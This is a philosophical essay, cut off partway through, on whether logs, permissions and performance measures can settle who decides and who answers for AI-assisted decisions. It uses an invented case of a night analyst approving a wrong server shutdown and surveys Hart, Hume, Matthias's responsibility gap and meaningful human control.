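# Can responsibility for AI-assisted decisions be assigned by technical means?

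## What it means to assign responsibility for a decision

Philosophers, lawyers and computer engineers study responsibility for AI-assisted decisions, which people and AI systems reach together. Examples include a diagnosis from a scan that software has marked up and a bail ruling that a judge makes after seeing a computed risk score. Someone has the right to make such a decision, and someone must answer for the result. Organisations settle who these people are partly through written rules and partly through technical means, such as setting permissions and keeping logs. Under some recent proposals, they would also calculate each party's share of the blame. People disagree about whether technical means can assign responsibility, partly because they use "responsibility" to mean different things.

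Suppose a company sells medical supplies online. Its security operations centre, the team that watches its networks and responds to attacks, has one analyst on duty at night. At three in the morning, an AI tool marks traffic from the order server as the start of a ransomware attack and recommends disconnecting the server. The analyst, who is ten hours into a shift and has a long queue of other alerts, reads the recommendation and clicks "approve", and the server goes offline. By morning it is clear that the traffic came from a new backup job. The company has lost six hours of orders, including an urgent delivery to a clinic.

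The case is invented but plausible. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which security teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% of them unexamined, and other work in which up to 99% of alerts were false. A Microsoft speaker quoted in TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365* warned that isolating healthy machines on a wrong suspicion of ransomware would itself disrupt a business significantly.

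### Kinds of responsibility

Most modern lists of the kinds of responsibility go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) takes four from Hart: causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. Accountability and decision authority need to be distinguished from these four, because in the server case they may belong to still other people.

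Causal responsibility is the extent to which a person or system brought an outcome about. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory: something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The analyst's click, the tool's recommendation and the engineer's scheduling of the backup without telling the security team all pass this test, which does not rank causes. Porter and colleagues hold that causal responsibility is the only one of the four kinds that an AI system can fully share with people. They hold that a system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently.

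Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. The analyst's role includes checking alerts, and the manager who sets the rota has a duty to leave the analyst time to check them. Porter and colleagues give four criteria for assigning a duty fairly: it should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. An instruction to examine every alert carefully and also empty the queue by dawn probably fails the last two.

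Decision authority is the recognised right to make, approve or stop a decision, which is different from the ability to do so. Suppose a company's rules allow only the head of IT operations to disconnect the order server, but the software shows every analyst an "approve" button. An analyst can then approve the disconnection without having the authority to do so.

Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise. It might fall mainly on the manager, if the manager knew that exhausted analysts were approving whatever the tool recommended and let it continue. It might also fall on a salesperson who concealed the tool's rate of false alarms. If everyone behaved reasonably, there may be nobody to blame even though someone seems to deserve it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

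Accountability asks for less than blame. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum: the actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The head of security, asleep at three in the morning, may have to explain the outage to the board all the same. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, shows with an everyday case why explaining comes before blaming. If I drive into your parked car, you will expect an explanation at once, but you will hold back your blame until you have heard it, since I may have swerved to avoid a child. In ordinary moral life, Duff argues, people have to answer even for harm they did by innocent accident, and a good answer then clears them. (Usage varies: Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for being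 open to blame.)

Liability is the legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment. According to Porter and colleagues, a customer who sues for negligence under common law must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm within the scope of that duty. If the analyst was negligent, the company may have to pay, because the law often makes employers liable for the wrongs of their employees. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, notes that the employer need not have contributed to the harm. Criminal law sometimes requires no fault at all. Duff gives the example of an English offence of letting polluting matter into controlled waters, which a person could commit without any way of knowing that it was happening. Duff thinks such convictions are unjust, but they show that a person can be liable without being morally at fault.

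Some of these kinds of responsibility depend on others. According to Porter and colleagues, a person must have been a cause of an outcome to be morally responsible for it, and must also have fallen short of some moral duty or standard to deserve blame. Laypeople also distinguish between kinds of responsibility, though not always where philosophers do. In a survey experiment on AI-assisted bail decisions, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), participants assigned tasks, authority and obligations more to humans than to AI systems, but assigned causation, blame and liability to both in similar measure. This is evidence of how people assign blame, but it doesn't establish whether blaming a machine makes sense.

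After an accident, people tend to ignore these distinctions and blame whoever was closest. Researchers call that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the shock of a crash, or a "liability sink" when lawsuits are involved. Porter and colleagues give the example of the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but was the only one held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. In the server case, the analyst is the obvious person to be blamed in this way.

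### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew, or were in a position to know, what they were doing and what might follow. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces these conditions through Hart back to Aristotle. Duff illustrates both with a Ming vase. I lack control if a running child knocks me into your vase, and I lack knowledge if I open a door and hit the vase you had just put behind it. In both cases I help to cause the breakage but am not to blame for it.

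The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four parts of the knowledge condition. To be blameworthy, a person must plausibly be aware of what they are doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and an alternative to it. Philosophers dispute the details, especially the last item. The analyst knew that the click would disconnect a server. It is less certain whether the analyst also knew that a clinic's delivery depended on the server, or that calling the head of IT was an option. Ignorance is not always an excuse, because a person can be to blame for being ignorant. An analyst who skipped the training session on the tool's typical errors has a weaker excuse than one whose employer never offered any training.

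AI advice can erode a person's knowledge, because the person sees a recommendation and little of what produced it. Merel Noorman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), describes American judges who used risk scores without fully understanding how the software calculated them. People also misjudge how far to trust a machine. An operator of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, had grown so used to harmless error messages that she failed to notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient. Others have trusted a machine too much. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Two warships nearby had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but their captains assumed that the cruiser's advanced defence system gave its crew better information. A night analyst who has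 seen hundreds of false alarms and has no quick way to check the next one could make either error. Noorman also notes that computers can improve a user's understanding of the consequences by finding patterns that no person could find by hand. Without the tool, the analyst might have missed a real attack.

A person has less control when software narrows what they can do. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short flights in which the drone ran into trouble. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions open, or greyed out all but four, two or one. The researchers arranged for the last flight to end in a crash whatever the participant did.

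People with a single permitted action made better decisions over the earlier flights. They also felt less morally responsible for the crash than the other groups, and reported less knowledge and a weaker causal link to the outcome. Faas and colleagues found no significant difference in felt responsibility among people with two, four or six options, so having two options may make people feel as responsible as having six. The study measured how responsible people felt in a simulation, which may differ from whether they were at fault. Still, the analyst's screen, with one recommendation and one prominent button, resembles the most restricted version of the drone task.

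Tiredness is a further difficulty. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an effective overseer needs: the causal power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. The analyst may have had a working "reject" button and a readable alert but, after ten hours, too little self-control to use either.

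### Three arrangements of human and machine

How much control a person has depends on whether they approve each action, supervise and can intervene, or leave the system to act alone. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish approving from supervising by cause and effect. A human in the loop is a "gate", because no decision takes effect without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is a "switch", because the process runs to its end by default but the person can stop or change it. If the tool had announced that it would disconnect the server in sixty seconds unless someone cancelled, the analyst would have been on the loop, and falling asleep would have had the same effect as agreeing.

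The protection an approval requirement offers depends on how carefully the approver considers each decision. Baum and Laux observe that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but oversees nothing. A well-prepared supervisor with a veto may protect people better. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency" to prevent harm.

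Security software already works in the third way. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which its Defender software isolated an infected computer 128 seconds after the first serious alert. No employee approved the isolation or had to act during it. But customers can exempt chosen services from isolation in advance, and security staff can release a computer later. Baum and Laux treat setting such limits beforehand as a form of supervision in its own right, provided that someone inspects the results and revises the limits.

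Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, expect this form to matter most for AI agents, systems that carry out long series of actions towards a goal. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a professor's correspondence an hour. There would be little point in having the agent if the professor had to approve every message, and a monthly review of the overall pattern would come too late to prevent it from leaking a confidence. They propose that the professor write down rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, then read the logs and amend the rules.

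### Technical means and three questions

Technical means are the measurements, logs, permissions, formulas and design rules that people use to determine who makes a decision or who answers for it. A statute or a job description can also assign these roles, but people have to read it and comply. Software enforces a permission automatically by blocking approvals from any account that lacks it.

The plainest example is a setting in one of Microsoft's security products, described in its guide *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*. Customers could choose full automation, under which the software dealt with malicious files at once, or one of several levels at which some or all actions needed a person's approval. If an action was still waiting after seven days, it lapsed and the software treated it as rejected. Customers who joined on or after 16 August 2020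 started with full automation, while earlier customers started with approval required for every file. If two companies never changed the setting, the software could therefore decide at one and a person at the other because they had signed up a week apart. Microsoft recommended full automation to everyone, saying that customers who used it had 40% more high-confidence malware removed.

The server case raises three questions, and technical means bear on each differently. The first is who in fact decided. A log can show that the analyst's account sent the approval at 3:04, but it cannot easily show whether the analyst weighed the recommendation or merely passed it on. If the analyst merely passed it on, whoever configured the tool arguably did most of the deciding. The second question is whether the analyst, the head of IT or the software ought to decide about the order server at night. The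 third is who ought to answer to the clinic and to the board, and how, whether by explaining, apologising, paying or resigning.

People often confuse the question of who can answer for a decision with the question of who ought to make it. A slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which Trystan Goetze discusses in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* on the Blog of the APA, stated that a computer "can never be held accountable" and "therefore" must never make a management decision. One can accept the premise and reject the conclusion, for instance by letting software disconnect servers and making a named person answer for every disconnection. Baum, Kiener and colleagues defend a position of this kind. They argue that the person who sets an agent's rules must answer for what it does, even when that person is not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. This is a claim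 about who ought to answer, and it is a separate question whether any record of who in fact decided could establish such a claim.

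## The argument that assigning authority is a question of values

The argument that no such record could establish it is short, and it covers the right to decide as well as the duty to answer:

1. Technical findings describe what happened and what each person or system was able to do.
2. An assignment says who ought to decide, or who ought to answer for the result.
3. No such duty follows from technical findings alone.
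4. Therefore every assignment needs a normative premise, a premise about what ought to be the case.

Suppose the security log shows that the tool recommended disconnecting the order server at 3:02, that the analyst had the recommendation open for eleven seconds, and that the approval went out at 3:04. One director concludes that the analyst ought to answer to the clinic. This conclusion requires a further premise, such as "whoever approves a disconnection ought to answer for its effects". A second director thinks that whoever draws up the rota ought to answer for what exhausted staff approve, and so concludes that the manager ought to answer. The two directors agree about every entry in the log. More entries might change a director's mind, but only because that director already has a view about which entries matter.

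The word "able" in the first premise can mislead, because having authority looks like a kind of ability. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, discusses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's example of a police chief who cannot marry a couple, though a justice of the peace can. The chief may know the ceremony by heart and pass any test of skill, but still lacks a power that only a legal rule can give.

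Software permissions are a poor guide to such powers. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), a paper on how organisations settle who decides, gives the hypothetical example of a consumer-goods company that lets an AI agent pre-approve discounts and configures it from the official list of roles. The agent correctly blocks a new regional director, but it cannot recognise that the staff rely on somebody else, who has no formal authority in the system. The company could find out who actually decides about discounts by surveying its staff, but it would still have to settle whether that person should.

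### Hume on "is" and "ought"

The claim that no duty follows from findings alone goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In Book III of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, he complained that writers on morality reason for a while about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then suddenly write "ought" in every sentence. Since "ought" expresses a new relation, he wanted them to explain how they could deduce it from statements of an entirely different sort. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* gives the usual reading, which is that nobody can deduce a conclusion containing moral words from premises that contain none.

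On this reading, the point is about logic, and it has trick exceptions. For example, "the server went offline" implies that either the server went offline or the analyst ought to resign. But nobody could use that deduction to show that the analyst ought to resign, so the exceptions don't help anyone who wants to assign responsibility.

Hume supports the point with the example of a sapling that outgrows and kills its parent oak. The causal relation is the same as when a child murders a parent, yet nobody thinks the sapling guilty, so the child's guilt cannot consist in that relation. One could reply that the sapling had no will. Hume answers that a will is only another cause of the same relation, which is not very convincing, since most people think that what an agent knew and intended matters a great deal. His example of wilful murder is stronger. He lists everything in the case, including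 the passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, and finds no further fact that is the vice. A log of the server case could likewise include the analyst's every thought without containing the statement that the analyst was to blame.

The argument about assignments doesn't depend on Hume's further conclusion that vice lies in the observer's feeling of disapproval. Someone who believes in objective moral truths can accept all four steps, provided those truths appear among the premises.

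The argument also doesn't show that the missing premise is hard to find. If the analyst had taken a bribe to disconnect the server, everyone would assume the premise without noticing, and in practice the log would be enough to settle the matter. The argument matters in practice only where people disagree about the premise, as the two directors do.

### Letting the better performer decide

Organisations might hope to avoid such disagreements by giving each task to whoever performs it better, which they can measure. A 2024 UK government concept note, written for the armed forces by Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle, repeats the common view that people are better at improvising and exercising judgement, and machines at responding quickly and doing repetitive work. Such lists go out of date quickly. The Cipher Brief's *the limits of human oversight at machine speed* argues that in some narrow cyber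 tasks AI can now carry out the whole process better than the people it assists. If an attacker's AI can exploit a weakness within minutes, a defender who sends every fix to a person for review may act too late.

But calling one decision-maker "better" requires comparing different kinds of error. Suppose the order server sets off 1,000 alerts in a year, of which ten are real attacks. Acting alone, the software would disconnect the server in all ten attacks and in 40 false alarms. The analysts would disconnect it in eight of the attacks and in five false alarms. The analysts are more accurate, with seven mistakes to the software's 40, but they miss two attacks and the software misses none. Let M be the harm from a missed attack and F the harm from a needless outage. The analysts' mistakes then do 2M + 5F of harm, and the software's do 40F. The software does better only if 2M is greater than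 35F, so a missed attack must be more than 17.5 times as bad as a needless outage.

Testing can measure the number of errors but not that ratio. An accountant could estimate part of it from lost sales. The rest depends on how much the company cares about harms it may never have to pay for, such as a late delivery to a clinic.

The ratio would be unnecessary if the software both missed fewer attacks and caused fewer needless outages, because it would then be better however one weighed the two errors. Measurement would then nearly settle who should do the task, provided everyone agreed that the aim was to avoid those errors. Walker and Smeddle consider the view that people should judge human and machine decisions by their effects alone. They reply that a machine's decision may count as acceptable and still have side effects that people find unacceptable. In that case, somebody chose a measure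 of success that left out something people cared about.

Even a flawless performer might not be the one who should answer for the result. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a paper on how managers use AI, explicitly adopts the "normative premise" that giving a system a cognitive task does not by itself discharge the obligations of a human role. Software may produce an explanation on request, but that is different from holding a position in which one accepts evaluation and provides a remedy. In the server case, the tool could give the clinic a clear account of the outage, but someone would still have to decide whether to apologise and pay. Comparing performance can therefore help a great deal in deciding who should watch the server, but very little in deciding who should answer to the clinic.

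### Measuring moral facts

A more philosophical objection is that "is" and "ought" are not so separate. Naturalists in ethics hold that moral facts are natural facts, much as water is H2O. If an act's wrongness is, say, its tendency to cause avoidable suffering, then investigators could in principle measure it, and they might be able to tell from a sufficiently detailed log who had acted wrongly.

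The difficulty is knowing what to measure. One naturalist might hold that responsibility belongs to whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. In the server case that is probably the engineer, who could have told the security team about the backup job in a one-line message. Another might hold that it belongs to whomever well-informed people would resent, and they might resent the manager who knew about the tired analysts. Investigators could find out who could most easily have prevented the harm and whom people would resent, but they couldn't learn from the results which of the two responsibility consists in.

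Hume's own theory has the same problem. If vice is a feeling of disapproval in the observer, a survey could detect it. In the experiment on bail decisions described earlier, participants blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree, so a company that relied on raw feelings might have to blame its software. But Hume thought that disapproval counts as moral only when a person considers a character in general, without reference to their own interest, and that people correct their feelings by taking up "steady and general points of view". A survey designer who followed Hume would have to decide whose feelings passed that test, and might have to exclude customers who had lost orders.

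*The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on training AI systems to follow human values, finds the same gap in data about choices. A person who picks one option over another may be acting from deep conviction or on a whim, conforming to others, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence the system. More data about choices will not show what the person ought to have picked. The paper argues that designers only move the gap if they assume a moral framework and use data just to fill in its numbers, because choosing the framework is itself a normative commitment.

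That reply is correct, though moving the gap can be useful. Once a company has adopted the rule that whoever could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost is responsible for it, its engineers can do most of the remaining work by comparing costs. Moral naturalists can also point out that chemists discovered what water is by investigation, and that someone might discover what wrongness is in the same way. If they are right, the claim that no measurement could settle a moral question is too strong. But no such discovery has been generally accepted, and until one is, anyone who builds a moral measurement into software has to choose a moral theory first.

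### Contracts, statutes and commanders

Others accept that every assignment needs a normative premise but think this leaves philosophers little to do, since people already assign responsibility every day through contracts, statutes and military command. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, cites US Navy Regulations, under which a commanding officer is responsible for the ship even when absent. If a negligent collision happens while the captain is asleep, the Navy relieves the captain of command without first having to resolve a debate about moral responsibility. Duff, in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, treats such practices as part of the concept of responsibility. On this view, people are responsible for something only if others hold them responsible for it as part of a shared practice.

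The objection requires separating legal, normative and philosophical questions, which people easily confuse. Whether the analyst's contract makes the analyst answerable for outages is a legal question about what existing rules require, and a lawyer answers it by reading the contract and the law in force. Whether the analyst ought to be answerable is a normative question, and the company's board can settle it for the company by adopting a rule. What would make that rule fair and what it means to be answerable are philosophical questions.

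Hume's principle applies to legal answers too, even though they are facts about rules. If the contract names the analyst, the analyst legally ought to answer, but "legally ought" only means that the contract and the law require it. To conclude that the analyst really ought to answer, one also needs the premise that people should keep agreements of this kind. Most people accept that premise in ordinary cases, but it looks weaker if the company slipped the clause into the contract of a night worker who had no power to refuse an alert.

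Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI in software security, observes that every automated check compares software with a stated requirement, and that the requirement belongs to whoever the system is for. Ghanem's claim is that this owner, though fallible, is entitled to decide what the system ought to do. That right doesn't come from expertise in ethics. Ghanem also notes that current governance rules, such as the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight of some systems, make a named person or organisation responsible for an AI system's risks, and that a jurisdiction could choose otherwise.

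Philosophy is still needed where a rule is unclear or unfair. Suppose the company's handbook says that "the analyst on duty is responsible for containment", which covers actions such as disconnecting a computer to stop an attack from spreading. This could mean that the analyst makes the decision, explains it afterwards or bears the consequences if it goes wrong. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* recommends asking who owes an account, to whom, for which conduct and with what consequences. These questions build on Bovens's definition of accountability, and a manager could use them to rewrite the sentence in an afternoon. Separating the meanings of a word in this way is philosophical work, even when a manager does it. A clear rule can still be unfair if it makes the analyst a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures they had little power to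 prevent. Criticising such a rule requires a standard from outside the handbook.

The objection therefore refutes the view that companies must wait for philosophers before they assign authority, but not the four-step argument, because a commander's order and a contract clause both supply the normative premise.

### Ought implies can

Philosophers widely accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that a person ought to do something only if they are able to do it. Combined with this principle, a technical finding can lead to a conclusion about duties. The security teams mentioned earlier faced 4,484 alerts a day. One analyst who tried to read them all in an eight-hour shift would have about six seconds for each. No analyst can examine an alert carefully in six seconds, so this analyst has no duty to examine every alert carefully.

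This objection is stronger than the others because it lets engineers rule out some assignments. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) reports a focus group in which software architects agreed that a human must always be accountable. One participant doubted that people would accept a single person answering for a huge system run by AI. The remaining options were for the company that supplies the AI to pay for the damage, or for the organisation to employ enough staff to oversee the system properly. The limits of one person's capacity ruled out one option but did not settle the choice between the other two, which would put the costs on different people.

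Speed can rule out assignments in the same way. Ghanem points out that defenders must sometimes act before they can consult anyone, for example to cut off a computer that is sending out stolen data. Requiring a person to approve each such action would not provide real oversight. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person define in advance which actions the software may take by itself, all of them reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The software could take no other action without approval, however urgent. Engineers can measure how long it takes to reconnect a server, but whoever weighs the interests of the clinic against the risk of an attack must decide how long an outage the company should tolerate.

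The principle has two limits. It can show only that something is not somebody's duty, and it is itself a premise linking ability to duty, which nobody could find in a log. The four-step argument therefore still holds in the form given above, where the conclusion is only that findings cannot establish a duty.

The other limit is that "cannot" often means "cannot with the present staff and tools". The company could hire a second analyst, and whether it ought to spend the money is again a normative question. The principle also applies less directly to explaining and paying than to acting. A sleeping captain cannot turn the ship, but can explain afterwards how the crew had trained. Similarly, an employer can compensate a clinic for an outage that the employer had no chance to prevent.

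### Responsibility, authority and ability

Engineers who study human-machine systems have turned the link between duty and ability into a design rule. It comes from research on automated vehicles, and Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, extend it to AI systems in general. Meaningful human control is the requirement that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that people can trace its behaviour to someone who understands it. The rule puts three things in order for each person:

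responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Here a person's responsibility is the part of the system's control they must answer for, their authority is the part they are allowed to exercise, and their ability is the part they are able to exercise. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a car that warns its driver of danger at the last second. The driver has the authority to take over but too little time to steer to safety, so authority exceeds ability. The same can happen to a manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off an AI system's recommendations. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, worry about a military version, in which people using decision-support systems formally decide on the use of force, but time pressure and the systems' opacity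 leave them little influence over the decision.

Much of this can be tested. Engineers could test whether the night analyst's authority exceeds the analyst's ability by staging false alarms at the start of a shift and again after ten hours, and counting how many the analyst rejects. They could also check whether the analyst has any source of information apart from the tool. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an essay on AI in warfare, warns that oversight may be illusory when the person and the machine rely on identical inputs. To test whether responsibility exceeds authority, engineers could compare the analyst's written duties with the permissions in the software. It does if the handbook makes the analyst answerable for every disconnection but the software provides no way to reject one.

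A test cannot show how much ability is enough. If the analyst rejects 80% of the staged alarms at hour ten, someone must still judge whether that is enough to justify leaving the decision with the analyst. The rule also does not determine how to fix a mismatch. When responsibility exceeds authority, the company can satisfy the rule by giving the analyst either more authority or less responsibility.

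The rule also sets only an upper limit, so a company could satisfy it by making nobody responsible for anything. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues avoid this result by adding that only humans can bear responsibility and that those who exert more control should carry more of it. Filler supplies a lower limit with the maxim that "responsibility follows authority", meaning that whoever may authorise an action must answer for it. Combined with the rule, the maxim makes responsibility equal to authority. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the place of human judgement in autonomous AI systems, states that the two must match and adds that designating someone is not enough for high-consequence decisions. All of these premises are normative, and they are not equally easy to accept. The demand that people answer only for what they could control rests on fairness, while the demand that someone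 always answer rests more on the interests of victims and the public.

Designers sometimes break the rule knowingly. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated driving, the car could take over in an emergency that left the driver too little time to react, but the driver kept the authority to override it. The researchers knew this broke the rule, but the law at the time required that a driver could always override the automation.

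Some workers end up in such a position without anyone having planned it. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from AI, found that in finance automated systems approved or refused applications, and workers then had to explain the decisions to customers. The system held the authority, and the workers kept some of the responsibility. Whether this is unfair depends on what they had to answer for. It is reasonable to ask someone to pass on a decision they didn't make if they know the reasons for it, but blaming them for a refusal would be harder to justify.

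### Traceability and accountability

When software takes part in a decision, engineers often offer a detailed log as proof that someone is accountable. Filler distinguishes traceability from accountability. Traceability is a technical attribute, the ability to use a system's logs, the origins of its data and the path of its decisions to reconstruct how it reached an output. Accountability is a moral and legal condition in which a human must answer for the consequences of what they did or failed to do.

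Traceability and accountability can each exist without the other. The company in the server case might keep a perfect record of the night's events but have no rule about who answers to customers. If the logging had failed that night, the board could still demand an explanation from the head of security, though it would struggle to judge whether the explanation was true.

Logs help with that judgement. Filler argues that AI can improve traceability because a system can record the information it considered and the options it rejected far more objectively than a person under stress can remember them. On this view, an audit trail gives a commander's superiors the evidence they need to hold the commander to account, and it doesn't absolve anyone. Filler therefore recommends tamper-resistant logs, but insists that they support accountability and don't replace it.

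The timing of an assignment also matters. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask for two links between a system's actions and people. Investigators should readily be able to trace any outcome back to the human decisions that led to it, and anyone who makes a decision with moral implications should be aware of their responsibility when they make it. A log can provide the first link but not the second, because an analyst who learns from it the next morning that the company regards them as the responsible person did not know this when they made the decision.

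Filler goes further and claims that any accountability gap AI creates results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, not from the technology itself. Filler would hold developers accountable for foreseeable design flaws, operators for their judgement in context, commanders for authorising the system's use, and states for the legal framework. The evidence for the claim comes mostly from military practice, where a chain of command already exists and regulations set out who is accountable at each level. An online shop that buys its security tool from one company and hires its night staff through another has no such chain unless its contracts create one.

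## Learning machines and the claim that nobody is responsible

If Filler is right, an institution can prevent any accountability gap by organizing itself well. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that this is not enough when machines learn, because nobody controls such a machine well enough to deserve blame for what it does. The paper introduced the term "responsibility gap", and philosophers still disagree about whether such gaps exist.

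### Matthias's argument

Matthias's argument begins with ordinary machines. If I burn my house down with a candle, I am responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. He attributes the difference to control. Users learn what a machine will do from its operating manual or, in the case of a candle, from common knowledge, and this transfers control from the maker to them. Users are then responsible for what happens while the machine works as specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't.

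Learning machines upset this arrangement:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. A learning machine keeps changing the rules it acts on while people are using it, in response to what it encounters.
3. Its maker therefore cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation, and cannot tell users what to expect.
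4. So neither the maker nor the user has enough control over its particular actions.
5. So it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for those actions, and nobody else is a better candidate.

Matthias illustrates the change with two versions of a vehicle on Mars. In the first, a technician on Earth steers it by remote control. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. In the second, the vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each crossing was, and avoids ground that looks difficult. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the technician can point out that no human command sent it there. The programmer can reply that the program was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars.

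A lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower raises the same problem. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average waiting time will approach the best possible, but it cannot predict what the lift will do on a given afternoon. The lift learns by trial and error, so the manufacturer cannot rule out errors without stopping it from learning.

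Programmers lose control gradually. A traditional programmer writes every instruction and can find and correct a faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers, and Matthias holds that its designer can only find out what it has learned by testing it. With genetic programming, in which programs evolve by variation and selection, the machine writes the code as well. An agent that moves around the internet may do harm long before its maker finds out. Matthias thinks that people will not give up such machines, because no simpler machine can handle tasks like automated diagnosis or traffic control.

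Something similar could happen in the server case. Suppose the security tool learns from the analysts' clicks, and months of approvals by tired analysts have trained it to recommend disconnection at the slightest anomaly. The vendor did not know the habits of this company's night shift, and the analyst did not know the tool was learning from each click, so both could say they had no control over what it became.

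Engineers can check whether a machine was unpredictable. If the vendor's own trials had shown the tool mistaking new backup jobs for ransomware, the vendor could have predicted the error and could not use unpredictability as an excuse. But no trial can show that somebody had too little control to be responsible, because that depends on how much control justice requires. Concluding that nobody is responsible therefore needs a normative premise, just as assigning responsibility to someone does, and Matthias supplies one in step 1.

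Matthias also demands a high degree of predictability before assigning responsibility. A manufacturer might know that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but Matthias dismisses such figures because they don't rule out a particular error. Yet we often hold people responsible for risks they could only estimate. We blame someone who drives fast past a school, even though they cannot predict which child will run out.

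In one of Matthias's own examples, a program diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in places that have no senior pathologist. It very rarely misses a cancer, but its programmer achieved this by letting it wrongly diagnose more healthy people. The programmer cannot know which healthy people will be misdiagnosed, but chose to let their number increase. Matthias says that the programmer did the best anyone could. That may justify the choice, but it doesn't show that the programmer lacked control.

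### Weapons that choose their targets

The argument has been especially influential in the debate about autonomous weapons. Goetze (2022) illustrates it in *Mind the Gap* with Paul Scharre's story about leading a sniper team in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters sent out a small girl as a scout, and she radioed the team's position. According to Scharre, the law of war would have allowed the soldiers to shoot her, but none of them suggested it. Goetze asks who would be responsible for her death if a squadron of autonomous drones had been there instead and had shot her.

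In a 2007 paper on "killer robots", Robert Sparrow argues that nobody could be responsible for what a learning weapon does. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), explain how he rules out each candidate. The programmers are not responsible, because a weapon that learns may act on its experience more than on its original program. The commander is not responsible, because orders no longer directly determine which targets the weapon selects. The weapon itself could be responsible only if it had an inner life as complex as a person's and could express it in ways that make moral demands on us, and Sparrow considers it too simple for that. Heather Roff reaches the same conclusion, but adds that programmers have a duty to take care and may be partly responsible if they neglect it.

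Johannes Himmelreich, whom Oimann and Tollon also discuss, objects that a commander who cannot control whether a weapon causes a particular harm can still control the risk of that harm. In Goetze's example, the commander could have kept the drones on the ground. His objection seems right if the commander knew that the drones would treat any child with a radio as a fighter. But if the commander had good reason to think the risk was tiny, nobody is to blame for the girl's death. Testers could estimate the risk, but someone else has to judge whether it was small enough to take.

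The objection also applies only where there is a commander. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, points out that other cases have no one in that role, for example when a self-driving car makes an error its developers could not reasonably have predicted.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias described only one of several gaps, and that learning is only one of their causes. They distinguish four:

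- A culpability gap opens when nobody deserves blame for a harm. A partly automated car might crash although the driver, the carmaker, its software suppliers and the licensing agency all have good excuses, because none of them could individually have predicted or prevented the crash.
- A moral accountability gap opens when people cannot explain their conduct to one another. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
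- A public accountability gap opens when officials cannot explain their decisions to the public. Virginia Eubanks has described private contractors who could not or would not explain errors in the software that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits.
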